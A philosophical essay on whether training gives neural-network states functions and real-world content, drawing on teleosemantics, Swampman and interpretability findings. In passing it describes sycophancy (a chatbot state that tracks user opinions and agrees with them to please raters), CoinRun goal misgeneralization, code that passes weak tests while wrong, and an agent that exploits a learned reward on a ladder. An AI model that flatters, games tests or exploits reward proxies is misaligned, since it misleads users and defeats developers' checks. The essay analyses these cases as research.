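The training data gave the unit the right answer in all four cases. The rat only finds out whether food follows what it happened to do. To see how much this matters, suppose the same unit learns from rewards, and its output is now the probability that it presses a bar. A press with the light on earns 1, a press in the dark costs 1 in wasted effort, and not pressing earns 0. A standard rule for learning from rewards is

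change in weight = reward × (action − output) × input,

where the action is 1 for a press and 0 otherwise.

The unit starts by pressing at random half the time. On average, one pass through the four cases adds 0.5 to the light weight and 0 to the tone weight, half of the first step with correct answers. But a single pass can differ from this average. If the unit never presses during the pass, it learns nothing from it. If it happens to press only when the light and tone are both on, both weights rise by 0.5, and it will respond to the irrelevant tone until later trials correct this.

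If a person labels thousands of photographs "cat" to train a network, the network's state for cats may seem to get its content from that person's labels. This is less of a worry for pretraining, where nobody writes out the answers because the next word of the text serves as the answer. Pretraining is more like the classical conditioning of Pavlov's dogs, in which food follows the bell whatever the dog does. The rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed for classical conditioning in 1972 has the same form as the rule for our unit. It makes the change in an association proportional to the difference between the reinforcement that occurs and the amount predicted from all the stimuli together.

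The comparison with classical conditioning is imperfect, though. According to Shea, a newly conditioned association has only the very general function of tracking something useful that correlates with patterns in the animal's input. That function comes from the evolution of the learning mechanism. The association gets a more specific function when it begins to guide behaviour and feedback on the results stabilises that behaviour. A network in pretraining only predicts, and its learning mechanism did not evolve. Still, its predictions are its outputs, and the loss scores every one of them, so it seems fair to say that it learns from feedback on what it produces. Reinforcement learning, which developers often use after pretraining, is closer to the animal's case.

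### Does training select anything?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Traits that improve an animal's fitness are more likely to persist, and so are arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error. They conclude that an arrangement of weights has the function of doing whatever it did to reduce the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes create a clear goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

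They are probably right that randomness is unimportant. If a breeder could cause useful mutations on purpose, the resulting traits could still spread because of what they did. But natural selection also needs variants that exist and compete, such as frogs with different wiring. Gradient descent works on one version of the network and calculates how to change it. In our unit, it never tried a tone weight of 1 and rejected it for predicting badly. A clear goal doesn't make up for the lack of competing variants. An engineer who designs a bridge on paper also has a clear goal, but nobody would call the calculations natural selection.

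Justin Garson's theory is a good test because its notion of selection is unusually broad. On this theory, a thing's function is whatever it did that caused it to reproduce or last better than other members of the same population. Connections in a developing brain can have functions in this sense, since the brain forms more of them than it keeps and their activity affects which ones survive. But the theory requires a population in which some members reproduce or last better than others, and it isn't obvious what that population would be in a neural network.

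The population under selection could be a set of whole networks, since developers often train several versions and keep only the best. This is selection, but it has the same limitation as the orchestra's auditions. Choosing the best of twenty networks explains why a company uses that network, but not why a particular weight inside it has its value.

The population could instead be the connections within one network. In our unit, the light connection ended up stronger than the tone connection because of what each input occurred with. But neither connection disappeared, and Garson's theory is about which things last, not which grow stronger. Many training methods come closer to what the theory requires because they include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a weight starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, with no other changes, it falls to 0.37 after 100 steps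 and to less than 0.01 after 500. A weight that stays large despite the decay usually does so because it keeps helping to reduce the loss.

We could also compare gradient descent with a method that plainly selects. A program could make arbitrary changes to our unit and keep those that reduce the total loss, which starts at 2.77. It adds 1 to the tone weight, the loss rises to 3.01, and it undoes the change. It then adds 1 to the light weight, the loss falls to 2.01, and it keeps the change. The unit ends up with the same weights that one step of gradient descent produced, and in both cases it has them because food came with the light. It would be strange if the light input had a function after selection but not after gradient descent.

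A doubter could point out that a single step of gradient descent differs from trial and error. Trial and error keeps a change because of an effect the change had, whereas gradient descent makes a change because of an effect it calculates in advance, as an engineer might. But training takes many steps, and each begins by measuring how the network performs with its current weights. If raising the light weight had made the predictions worse, later steps would have lowered it again. By the end of training, the weight has its value partly because of effects it has had. This is a better reason to say that training confers functions than the fact that training has a clear goal.

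Shea avoids the question about populations altogether. An output is what Shea calls a stabilized function of a system if producing it has, in a systematic way, done at least one of the following:

- contributed to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
- contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it;
- contributed to the system's survival, if the system is an organism.

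Suppose someone learns to press F for one image and J for another, earning points exchangeable for money. The results of earlier presses explain why they now press F for the first image, and this explanation doesn't require knowing why money motivates them. Shea also counts learning from failure and from near misses. For example, a rat in a water maze learns to reach a hidden platform because not reaching it is unpleasant. This matters for networks because gradient descent depends on errors, and our unit changed its weights before it had made any confident predictions.

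Nothing in the account excludes machines, either. Shea describes a simple device that moves along a track and stops at a point set by an internal register. The register's value changes at random until the device happens to stop at a power source, and recharging then fixes the value. Stopping at the power source is then a function that the device has acquired by learning. Our unit would not meet all of Shea's requirements, because it responds to only one type of input and so isn't robust enough, but the way it acquired its weights seems acceptable.

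Some philosophers who take functions seriously are less confident. In July 2026, two philosophers discussed the problem in the same session of a European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference (ESPP, 2026). One of them, Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2026), writes in his abstract, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, that it is unclear whether training a deep network is genuine learning, "or at least the kind of learning that can ground representational functions". He had earlier defended a selection-based account of language models with Raphaël Millière, so he does not oppose the whole approach.

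Coelho Mollo considers whether existing theories of representation apply to AI systems unchanged, apply with important changes, or need to be replaced by a substantially different theory. In the abstract, Coelho Mollo treats the first possibility as unlikely, partly because networks don't undergo natural selection, which most theories prioritize. The second is plausible if a theory accepts other kinds of selection, perhaps including the learning-like processes of training. A new theory that also relied on information and selection might really be a modified version of existing ones. If it didn't rely on them, researchers would have less reason to study networks with methods borrowed from cognitive science.

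Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, goes further and argues that teleosemantics does not apply to language models at all. The theory became credible because it explained animals without language, which evolution selected for success in activities such as feeding and fleeing. Training selects a language model for producing adequate language, and Cojocariu believes the theory loses its explanatory force in that case. The objection is mainly about what training selects for, so someone could accept it and still agree that training confers functions of some kind, even if those functions turn out to concern only text.

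### Instincts or memories?

If training confers functions as natural selection does, a trained network might seem to have something like instincts when it is first used. It would then fail the origin condition, which requires learning by the individual. Dretske's remarks about robots don't settle this, because a language model is built and learns in the same process, pretraining.

There is a good case for calling trained weights instincts. A language model has nearly all of its abilities before anyone uses it, just as a cuckoo chick can push eggs out of the nest soon after hatching. All copies of the model have the same weights, much as members of a species share their inborn wiring. The obvious candidate for something like individual learning is what a model picks up during a conversation, which differs between copies.

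Evolution changes frogs by replacing them with other frogs, never by rewiring an individual. In pretraining, by contrast, a single network lasts throughout, and every change depends on how that network responded to particular pieces of text. Its weights can also store single facts, such as the date of a battle or the second line of a poem. Natural selection can't store such facts, because it responds only to conditions that affect survival and reproduction over generations.

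The amount of information also differs greatly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes. This is far too little to specify each of the brain's connections separately, since they probably number in the tens or hundreds of trillions, so development and learning must determine much of the wiring. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much as the genome. Copying the model reproduces every weight exactly, whereas a child does not inherit a copy of its parents' brain connections.

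"Memories" is also an imperfect word, since people can often remember where they learned something and a language model usually can't report which texts it learned a fact from. But the rat doesn't have to remember its training sessions for its pressing to count as learned. So memory is the better comparison for the network that went through training, and that network seems to meet the origin condition. The comparison with instinct is more convincing for a copy started later, because training had fixed all its weights before it existed.

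### Three networks with the same weights

Three units could each have a light weight of 1, a tone weight of 0 and a bias of 0, but get these values in different ways. The trained unit gets them from the training step above. An engineer who knows that food comes with the light types them into the hand-written unit, and someone makes the copied unit by copying the trained unit's file. All three produce the same output for every input. The same comparison is possible for more complicated networks, because compilers such as Tracr can turn a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, without any training.

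Only the trained unit meets the origin condition. In the hand-written unit, the light controls the output because the engineer believed that the light predicted food, so the unit is like a thermostat. Shea would still allow it to have functions, since deliberate design is another source of them. But he sets designed functions aside when explaining original content, because they depend on what the designer had in mind.

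The copied unit is a harder case. It has never processed a training example, so it fails if only its own experience counts. Almost every language model in use would then fail too, because companies run many copies of the trained weights, often on machines that took no part in the training. One could reply that the individual is the model and not a copy on a particular machine, much as a song is the same song at every performance. But two copies can't be the same model just because their numbers match, or the hand-written unit would share the trained unit's past. They have to be connected by descent. The copied unit has a light weight of 1 because the trained unit did, and the trained unit did because food went with the light. So Dretske's explanation extends to the copied unit, even though the learning happened elsewhere.

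We could also think of copying a network as reproduction. People copy networks that work well, so useful weights spread because of what they do. This looks like Shea's evolutionary source of functions, and a copied unit would inherit its functions as a frog does. States that the original network learned would then be hardwired in the copy.

If the three units behave identically, we might wonder why their pasts should matter. Davidson's swamp copy, often called Swampman, is an extreme case, because neither learning nor design explains how it is organised. Ruth Millikan replies that scientific categories group things that are alike for a good reason. Animals that represent their surroundings are alike because they have similar evolutionary histories, whereas Swampman is like us only because philosophers stipulated that he is. On her view, he isn't a member of the category, so he can't show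 what membership requires.

Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, accepts this reply but thinks Swampman can be useful in another way. Neuroscientists sometimes learn what a brain area does by studying animals that lack it. If an animal without the area performs a task just as well, and in the same way, intact animals probably don't use the area for that task. This reasoning doesn't require the damaged animal to be an example of an intact one. Swampman lets us remove a history of selection in the same way and see whether our explanations get worse.

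Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Each laboratory would study how its subject remembers things and finds his way around. Richmond sees no reason why the scientists studying Swampman would explain him less successfully or use different methods. If so, representational explanations do not depend on a history of selection, and we shouldn't include such a history in the definition of representation.

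We can carry out this experiment with networks. If one research team studied the trained unit and another studied the hand-written one, all their measurements would agree, including the effects of changing the unit's inner workings. Testing a network alone therefore cannot establish whether it meets the origin condition. Millikan's reply is also weaker here than for Swampman, because the hand-written unit resembles the trained one for a good reason. The engineer and the training process both responded to the fact that food comes with the light.

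The past may still be relevant to some questions, despite the experiment. Richmond asks how a system's organisation supports its abilities and expressly leaves aside how it came to have them. Dretske wanted to know why the light controls the output at all. The correct answer to Dretske's question is different for the trained and hand-written units, and neither team could find it by examining the weights.

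Shea requires a history for a different reason. He thinks there is no difference between success and failure without one. Imagine two monkeys that lightning has just created. One reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. Shea holds that at first neither monkey is getting anything right or wrong. Once the first monkey has caught and eaten some grapes, its way of reaching has helped keep it alive, and learning has reinforced that behaviour, so reaching for grapes becomes its function. Richmond answers that scientists can explain a pattern of behaviour, or define success, without mentioning selection.

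Shea's view is easier to accept for monkeys than for networks. A swamp monkey lacks content only briefly, because it soon starts to learn and to keep itself alive. But if a fault in a computer's memory produced our unit's three numbers, and nobody ever trained the resulting network, it would never learn. Because it isn't an organism, it couldn't gain functions by surviving either. On Shea's view, it would keep predicting food correctly without ever representing anything. Landau and Keren suggest that Shea's account removes the need for language models to have evolved. This is true of models that people train, but an accidental network whose weights stay fixed would still lack content on his account.

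### Functions that come from use

If training history is so hard to apply to copies and accidents, perhaps a network's states get their functions from the people who make and use it, as we usually think artifacts do. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because people intend it to be, whatever process produced it. It is less clear how intentions could give functions to the parts of a network, since training produces those parts and engineers often don't know what they do. Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

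In the other talk from the conference session, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Iwan Williams (2026) replies that these beliefs are unnecessary. On Williams's account, a whole system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training task was to predict the next word. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

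Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater, and scientists have traced this to minerals that form plate-like structures and resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that could survive in the sea. Williams argues that the minerals therefore had the function of forming these structures. In the same way, a state inside a network could have the function of carrying information about food because that is how the state helps the network do what its users want, even if none of them knows about it.

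The three accounts give different verdicts on our units. Suppose that the people who trained the first unit never looked at its weights, and that someone now uses every unit to predict food:

| Unit | Did it learn its weights? | Did anyone intend the light input's role? | Does the light input have a deployment function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hand-written | No | Yes | Yes |
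| Copied | Only through the trained unit | No | Yes |
| Accidental | No | No | Yes |

Hurshman's criterion and the origin condition give opposite results for the trained and hand-written units. Because engineers chose the parts of a hand-written network, they understand those parts, and the network's states do not come from its own experience.

Williams gives three reasons for preferring deployment functions. They set a standard that a component can fail to meet, unlike a description of what the component causes. They allow for misrepresentation, since a state that should carry information about food may fail to do so. Selected functions share these two advantages, but Williams thinks deployment functions are more relevant to research. People who study the inside of AI models usually want to predict failures and make the models serve their users better, so they care about how a state contributes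 to the model's current work rather than how it contributed during training.

This seems right about much of the research, but on this view the content of a network's states depends on people's purposes, as with Dennett's drinks machine. If one laboratory uses our unit to predict food and another uses it to check whether a lamp is working, the same activation will mean "food is coming" in the first and "the lamp is on" in the second. Williams can accept this, since the proposal is about what makes sense of AI systems as artifacts. But deployment functions then provide derived content, and they can't show that a network has original content of the kind Dretske was trying to explain.

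Deployment functions also seem to leave out some states that researchers would most like to understand. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to give accurate answers, and one of the chatbot's internal states tracks what the user believes and makes the chatbot agree. The state doesn't make the answers more accurate, so it has no deployment function and, on this account, represents nothing. Yet a researcher trying to stop the chatbot from flattering people would naturally say that the state represents the user's opinion. If the chatbot learned to agree with users because human raters gave higher scores to answers they agreed with, its training history supports this description. The state came to influence the chatbot's answers because tracking opinions helped to earn those scores.

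## What training gives internal states the function of indicating

A chatbot that learned to agree with its users may have a state that tracks their opinions. But raters' approval may also have correlated with other things, such as a friendly tone, and a state that tracked one of those could have gained a similar influence on its responses. So even if training gives a network's states functions, we still have to ask what each state has the function of indicating. When two things always occur together in training, a developer may believe that a state tracks one of them and discover that it tracks the other only when the two stop occurring together.

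### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 different levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level, beside a wall. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

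How often the agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether it is looking for the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because it often ran into the coin on the way. The agent's skill at staying alive could explain the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

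The agent's network has two outputs. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the game so that the character could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimates were typically highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. An agent that followed these estimates would have stayed there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor went through it and kept moving right. Training on the same rewards had led the critic to respond to the wall and the actor to move right.

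These results rule out that the actor was steering by the sight of the coin or heading for the wall in order to stop there. But "move right" and "move away from the start" both predict what it did. The same ambiguity arose when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did. It could still have been looking for yellow things, bright things or anything that wasn't red.

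Knowing everything a state responds to would not settle what its function is. Millikan argued that the frog's state means food, and by the same reasoning, the state that sends the CoinRun agent to the right could have the function of indicating where the coin is, since going right earned points only because the coin was there. If so, once the coin has moved, the state is wrong and the agent is mistaken about where the coin is. The state could instead have the function of indicating the way to the end of the level, in which case it is still correct and the agent is pursuing something other than the coin. The agent makes the same moves either way, so we could not tell from a recording of its play which description is right. The second description is more useful for predicting what the agent will do next, but the first explains why going right was rewarded.

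### Changing the training record

In CoinRun's original training levels, an agent trying to get the coin would have earned the same reward as one trying to reach the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls such levels non-distinguishing, because they give no training signal against pursuing the wrong goal. A level with the coin in the middle is distinguishing.

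A few training levels that distinguish getting the coin from going to the right may be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of its training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then learned to find coins anywhere in a level. Armstrong and colleagues kept the original training levels and used an algorithm that compared them with images from the new levels. The algorithm produced two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "go to the right", and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After this one choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

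But distinguishing levels don't guarantee the right result if they are rare. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that one training level in 100 is distinguishing. An agent that always ignores the coin loses at most 1 point in that level, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training can stop at any agent within 0.02 of the best, it can stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an outcome is possible whenever

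α ≤ ε,

where α is the share of distinguishing levels and ε is the shortfall that training tolerates. They propose training the agent on whichever levels make it fall furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignored the coin would then meet mostly distinguishing levels, where its average shortfall could be as high as 1. In their experiments, methods of this kind were more reliable than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

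Levels that put the coin and the end of the level in different places also give us a better reason to say what a state is for. If a state gained control in those levels, it did so because it tracked the coin, and its tracking the end in most other levels no longer explains its role. Some ambiguity remains because every coin in the game is also a round yellow object.

### Two requirements for language models

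The same problem arises on a larger scale for language models. Sentences about Warsaw correlate with both facts about Warsaw and other sentences about Warsaw. If an internal state helps a model predict such sentences, it is unclear whether the state has the function of indicating the facts or the other sentences.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some states of language models are about the world and not only about text. Following teleosemantics, they require such a state to carry information about something in the world and to have acquired the function of carrying that information through a history of selection.

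They think models can easily meet the information requirement. People wrote the training text, and what they wrote depended partly on how things were. The connection is indirect, but so are many of ours. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) treats the same dependence as a weakness, because the people who write the text and rate the answers can distort the truth. But if someone has heard only lies about uranium, their false beliefs are still about uranium, so distortion seems to threaten a model's accuracy more than its connection to the world. A more serious worry is that people often use words when the things they refer to are absent, imaginary or long gone, which makes the correlation between "coconut" and coconuts weak. Such a weak correlation might still carry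 some information by the looser standard, but it would fall far short of Dretske's.

Selection is the harder requirement to meet, because a model's immediate task in pretraining is only to predict the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Internal states that help produce accurate answers survive this process because they carry information about the world, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states thereby acquire the function of carrying it. A state can have this function and still fail to perform it, as when the model invents a date. They limit the claim to subjects on which the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy.

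More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that pretraining could sometimes be enough. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a network may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their main evidence is the Othello network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the network's activations so that a square encoded as "yours" became "mine", and its predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. The network therefore seems to use the state of the board to make its predictions. But Othello has a fixed set of pieces, squares and rules, unlike most text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to have this effect only in limited domains.

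The two arguments can lead to different conclusions about identical networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine one model that is pretrained and fine-tuned, and another that is only pretrained but happens to end up with the same weights. The two models would answer every question alike. But if only fine-tuning can select states for carrying information about the world, then only the first model's states are about the world.

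### Word contexts and human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the same theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what people believe, as expressed in their writing and ratings. On this account, neither stage makes the states represent the facts themselves.

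The claim about pretraining is easiest to defend for the simplest language models. Word2Vec, from 2013, is a small network that learns to predict missing words from their neighbours and produces one list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word. As Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains, later work showed that one version of Word2Vec in effect compresses a large table of a quantity called pointwise mutual information. For a word w and a neighbouring word c, it is

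PMI(w, c) = log₂ [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))].

Suppose a text contains a million pairs of neighbouring words. "Warsaw" is the first word in 1,000 of them, "Poland" is the second in 2,000, and they occur together in 100. By chance they would occur together only twice, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(100/2), or about 5.6. This number depends only on the text, so it would stay the same if Poland moved its capital and nobody changed what they wrote.

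Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, argues that a word's embedding describes the contexts in which the word appears. The argument uses a theory like Millikan's, on which a state's content depends on what the state must match for the mechanism that uses it to do its job. In Word2Vec, the part of the network that uses the embedding has the job of predicting nearby words, so the embedding must match the word's usual surroundings. Mallory also considers embeddings to be what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe how things are and direct a response at the same time.

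This is a convincing account of Word2Vec, but it doesn't automatically extend to newer models. In a talk of the same title at Umeå University, Mallory chose Word2Vec as a relatively simple starting point, with no fine-tuning and none of the attention that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of a text. A word's embedding in Word2Vec is the same in every sentence, whereas a transformer's activations depend on the preceding text and so could track the situation that text describes, as the Othello network's activations track a particular game.

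The claim about fine-tuning is harder to answer. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers from memory and has a false belief about three of the questions. A model that always gave the true answer would please the rater 97 times, and a model that always gave the answer the rater believed would do so 100 times. On those three questions, training rewards the answer the rater believes over the true one. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always at the end of the level, so training did not favor reaching the coin over reaching the end.

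Millikan's reasoning about the frog also seems to support the challenge. Only real food could feed the frog, but a false answer that the rater believes gets the same reward as a true one. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this problem in their example by having the judges choose the more accurate answer, but real judges can only choose the answer that seems more accurate to them.

The best defence of their view is that raters' beliefs often depend on the facts. A rater who looks up the capital of Poland before judging an answer prefers "Warsaw" because it is the capital, and the fact then helps to explain why the answer succeeded. This defence is much weaker for popular misconceptions and for raters who don't check. So whether fine-tuning selects for tracking the facts may vary between subjects, and even between groups of raters. Even a state whose function is to indicate what people believe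 would be about something other than text.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a position between the two sides. On this view, the world shapes what people do, which shapes their language, and training turns patterns in that language into numerical patterns inside the model. Any resulting reference is derivative because it depends on people who refer to things in their own right. Rhee also doubts that reference usually links one word to one object, since how we use a name depends on many descriptions, distinctions and corrections. Rhee's account explains how a model could inherit a connection to Warsaw, but it doesn't show that training selected any state for preserving that connection.

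### Maps of colours and capitals

Researchers sometimes find that a model's activations are arranged like something in the world. For example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that the activations for colour words partly match the arrangement of the colours, so words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence, which means that the model's states can be paired with things outside it so that relations between the states match relations between the things.

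Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match like this is not enough. Some matches are coincidences, and others arise because the model's states match patterns in the text, which in turn match the world. For example, "turquoise" and "cyan" appear in similar sentences, so a model that tracked only the use of colour words would probably also have a map of colours.

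Two further conditions must hold for the match to give the states content about the world. The first is causal sensitivity, which means the relations between the states must affect what the model does. If some neurons in your brain were slightly redder than others, their order of redness might match the order of some things around you, but it would represent nothing because nothing in the brain responds to redness. Some relations in a language model do have effects. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that models answered questions about capitals partly by adding a particular list of numbers to their activations. When the researchers added the list themselves, it tended to change the model's "Poland" to "Warsaw" and "China" to "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

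The second condition, success relevance, requires that the model do its task better because its states match the world. Williams identifies the task from the model's training history. To test this idea, Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and most people still write "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is still a successful answer if the model's task is to predict likely words, but not if its task is to tell the truth. Williams thinks that fine-tuning on human ratings can give a model the task of telling the truth, because raters reject some answers for being false. On the view in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, however, the model's state would still match what people believe, so it wouldn't be wrong until people heard the news.

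A model whose task is to predict words might still use a map of the world. To predict what someone bad at geography would write, for instance, it could start from the real capital and then adjust the answer. Williams therefore proposes an experiment using cases where facts and word patterns differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the real capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, and separately to match the word patterns more closely. The change that improved performance more would show which match the model relies on. For a pretrained model, performance would have to be measured by the probability it gives to likely words, not by the number of true answers.

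Existing experiments come close to this. In 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues altered two pretrained models' activations to make the encoded locations of cities more or less accurate. Less accurate locations made the models much worse at naming the country a city was in, and more accurate ones helped slightly. Williams points out that Chen's team scored the answers for truth, which these models' training had not selected for, and did not vary how well the activations matched word patterns. The experiment therefore shows that the models use something that correlates with location, but it doesn't establish whether they succeed because their activations match real locations or because they match patterns in the text.

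### Three training signals

When a model is trained to predict the next word, its success depends on what somebody wrote. The facts matter only where they influenced the writer, so a model that predicts a common mistake where the writer made it gets a lower loss than one that corrects it. If the model is instead trained to please a human rater, success depends on the rater's preferences and beliefs, and the facts matter only as far as the rater knows or checks them.

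A program that tests the model's output can replace the rater in the last step. Suppose a model has to write code that returns the larger of two numbers, and a computer runs the code on the pairs (2, 5), (3, 7) and (1, 9). Success then depends on what the code does, whether or not anyone believes it works. But code that always returns the second number would also pass, because the larger number came second in every test. As in CoinRun, training has not separated what the developer wanted from something that always went with it. Adding the pair (8, 4) would separate them, since the faulty code would return 4.

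| Training signal | Success depends on | A mistake still succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | What the writer wrote | The writer made the same mistake |
| Pleasing a human rater | What the rater likes and believes | The rater shares the mistake or misses it |
| Running code against tests | What the code does in those tests | No test exposes the mistake |

Of the three, running code gives the strongest reason to say that a state tracks the facts, but only facts about how programs behave. It can't test claims about Poland. A program could compare the model's answer with a stored list of capitals, but success would then depend on what the list's author believed, and an old list would still reward "Warsaw" after the move to Kraków. Robots may extend direct checks to more of the world. In a 2026 restatement of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that learn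 from images, bodily states and actions together. They argue that some of these models' states survive training because those states help to choose actions with the right physical results.

Human ratings often affect the model less directly than the table suggests. Developers commonly train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict what raters would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Behavior that scores well can differ from what the raters wanted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment in which an agent played the game Montezuma's Revenge for rewards that another network had learned to assign. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Its success in training depended on the learned reward, which went up when the key was near. The reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely and never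 took the key.

A chatbot's states may have gone through all of these kinds of training, one after another. A state that pretraining favoured for predicting words about Warsaw might later help to please raters, and its function could then change, as the function of the penguin's flipper changed from flying to swimming. But if no later example depended on that state, it may have survived only because the later training never acted on it, and then that training gives us no reason to say its function has changed. There may also be no ordinary word for what a state tracks. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states could be partly "alien", since its training differs so much from a human life. If so, the state in this example may be about something other than Warsaw, the word "Warsaw" or people's beliefs about Warsaw.

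## Adaptation after the weights are fixed

Later training may give a state in a network a new function, but developers usually stop training a model once they release it. Like the wiring of the predators that kept avoiding harmless mimics, the model's weights then result from past conditions and don't change when conditions do. The model seems to fail the revision condition, because it will keep responding to a state that no longer carries the information it once did.

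The unit that learned to predict food from a light shows the problem in numbers. One training step gave it a light weight of 1 and left its tone weight and bias at 0. Suppose that food now comes exactly when the tone is on, whatever the light is doing:

| Light | Tone | Food now | Output with fixed weights | Output after one more step | Output after two more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
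| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

With fixed weights, the unit still predicts food when the light is on. Its total loss over the four cases rises from 2.01 under the old pattern to 3.01 under the new one, which is worse than the 2.77 of a unit that has learned nothing.

If training continues, the errors in the four rows are −0.5, +0.5, −0.73 and +0.27. The light is on in the last two rows, so its weight falls by 0.46, to about 0.54. The tone is on in the second and fourth, so its weight rises to about 0.77. All four errors affect the bias, which falls to −0.46. A second step moves the light weight to 0.32 and the tone weight to 1.49.

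Both versions meet the origin condition, because the same training gave the light its role. Only the version that keeps training meets the revision condition. That version also learns a new cue for food, but its two inputs limit it to a closed list of possible cues, so it doesn't meet the new-cue condition in the open-ended form that Dretske needed. Neither version meets the flexible-use condition, because the unit can only give a probability of food. The fixed version therefore satisfies the historical reading of Dretske's second argument but not the counterfactual one.

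### Learning without changing a weight

This unit can't adapt with fixed weights because it has no memory. Its output depends only on the light and tone in front of it. Suppose we add two activations that carry over from one trial to the next, a score for the light and a score for the tone. After every trial, each score changes by the same rule:

new score = 0.5 × old score + 0.5 × match,

where the match is 1 if the cue and the food were both present or both absent, and 0 otherwise. The network predicts food from whichever cue has the higher score.

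After food has followed the light for a long time, the light's score is close to 1 and the tone's might be 0.5. Food then begins to follow the tone, and on the first trial only the tone is on. The light's score falls to 0.5 and the tone's rises to 0.75, so the network relies on the tone from the next trial on, even though the numbers in the rule haven't changed.

In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce such a rule without anyone writing it by hand. They called this meta-reinforcement learning. They used a recurrent network, which feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, and gave it its own last action and last reward as inputs. They trained it on many short problems of the same kind, such as choosing between two slot machines whose payout rates changed from one problem to the next. A fixed preference for one machine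 would have been useless, so training favoured weights that led the network to identify the better machine in each problem.

Wang's team then fixed the weights and gave the network new problems. The network tried the machines and came to choose the better one more often, and it relied more on recent rewards when payouts were less stable. It had learned in two ways, slowly through changes to its weights over many problems and quickly through changes in its activations during a single problem. The team proposed that the brain may learn similarly, with dopamine slowly training the connections in the prefrontal cortex and the activity of its cells producing the fast learning.

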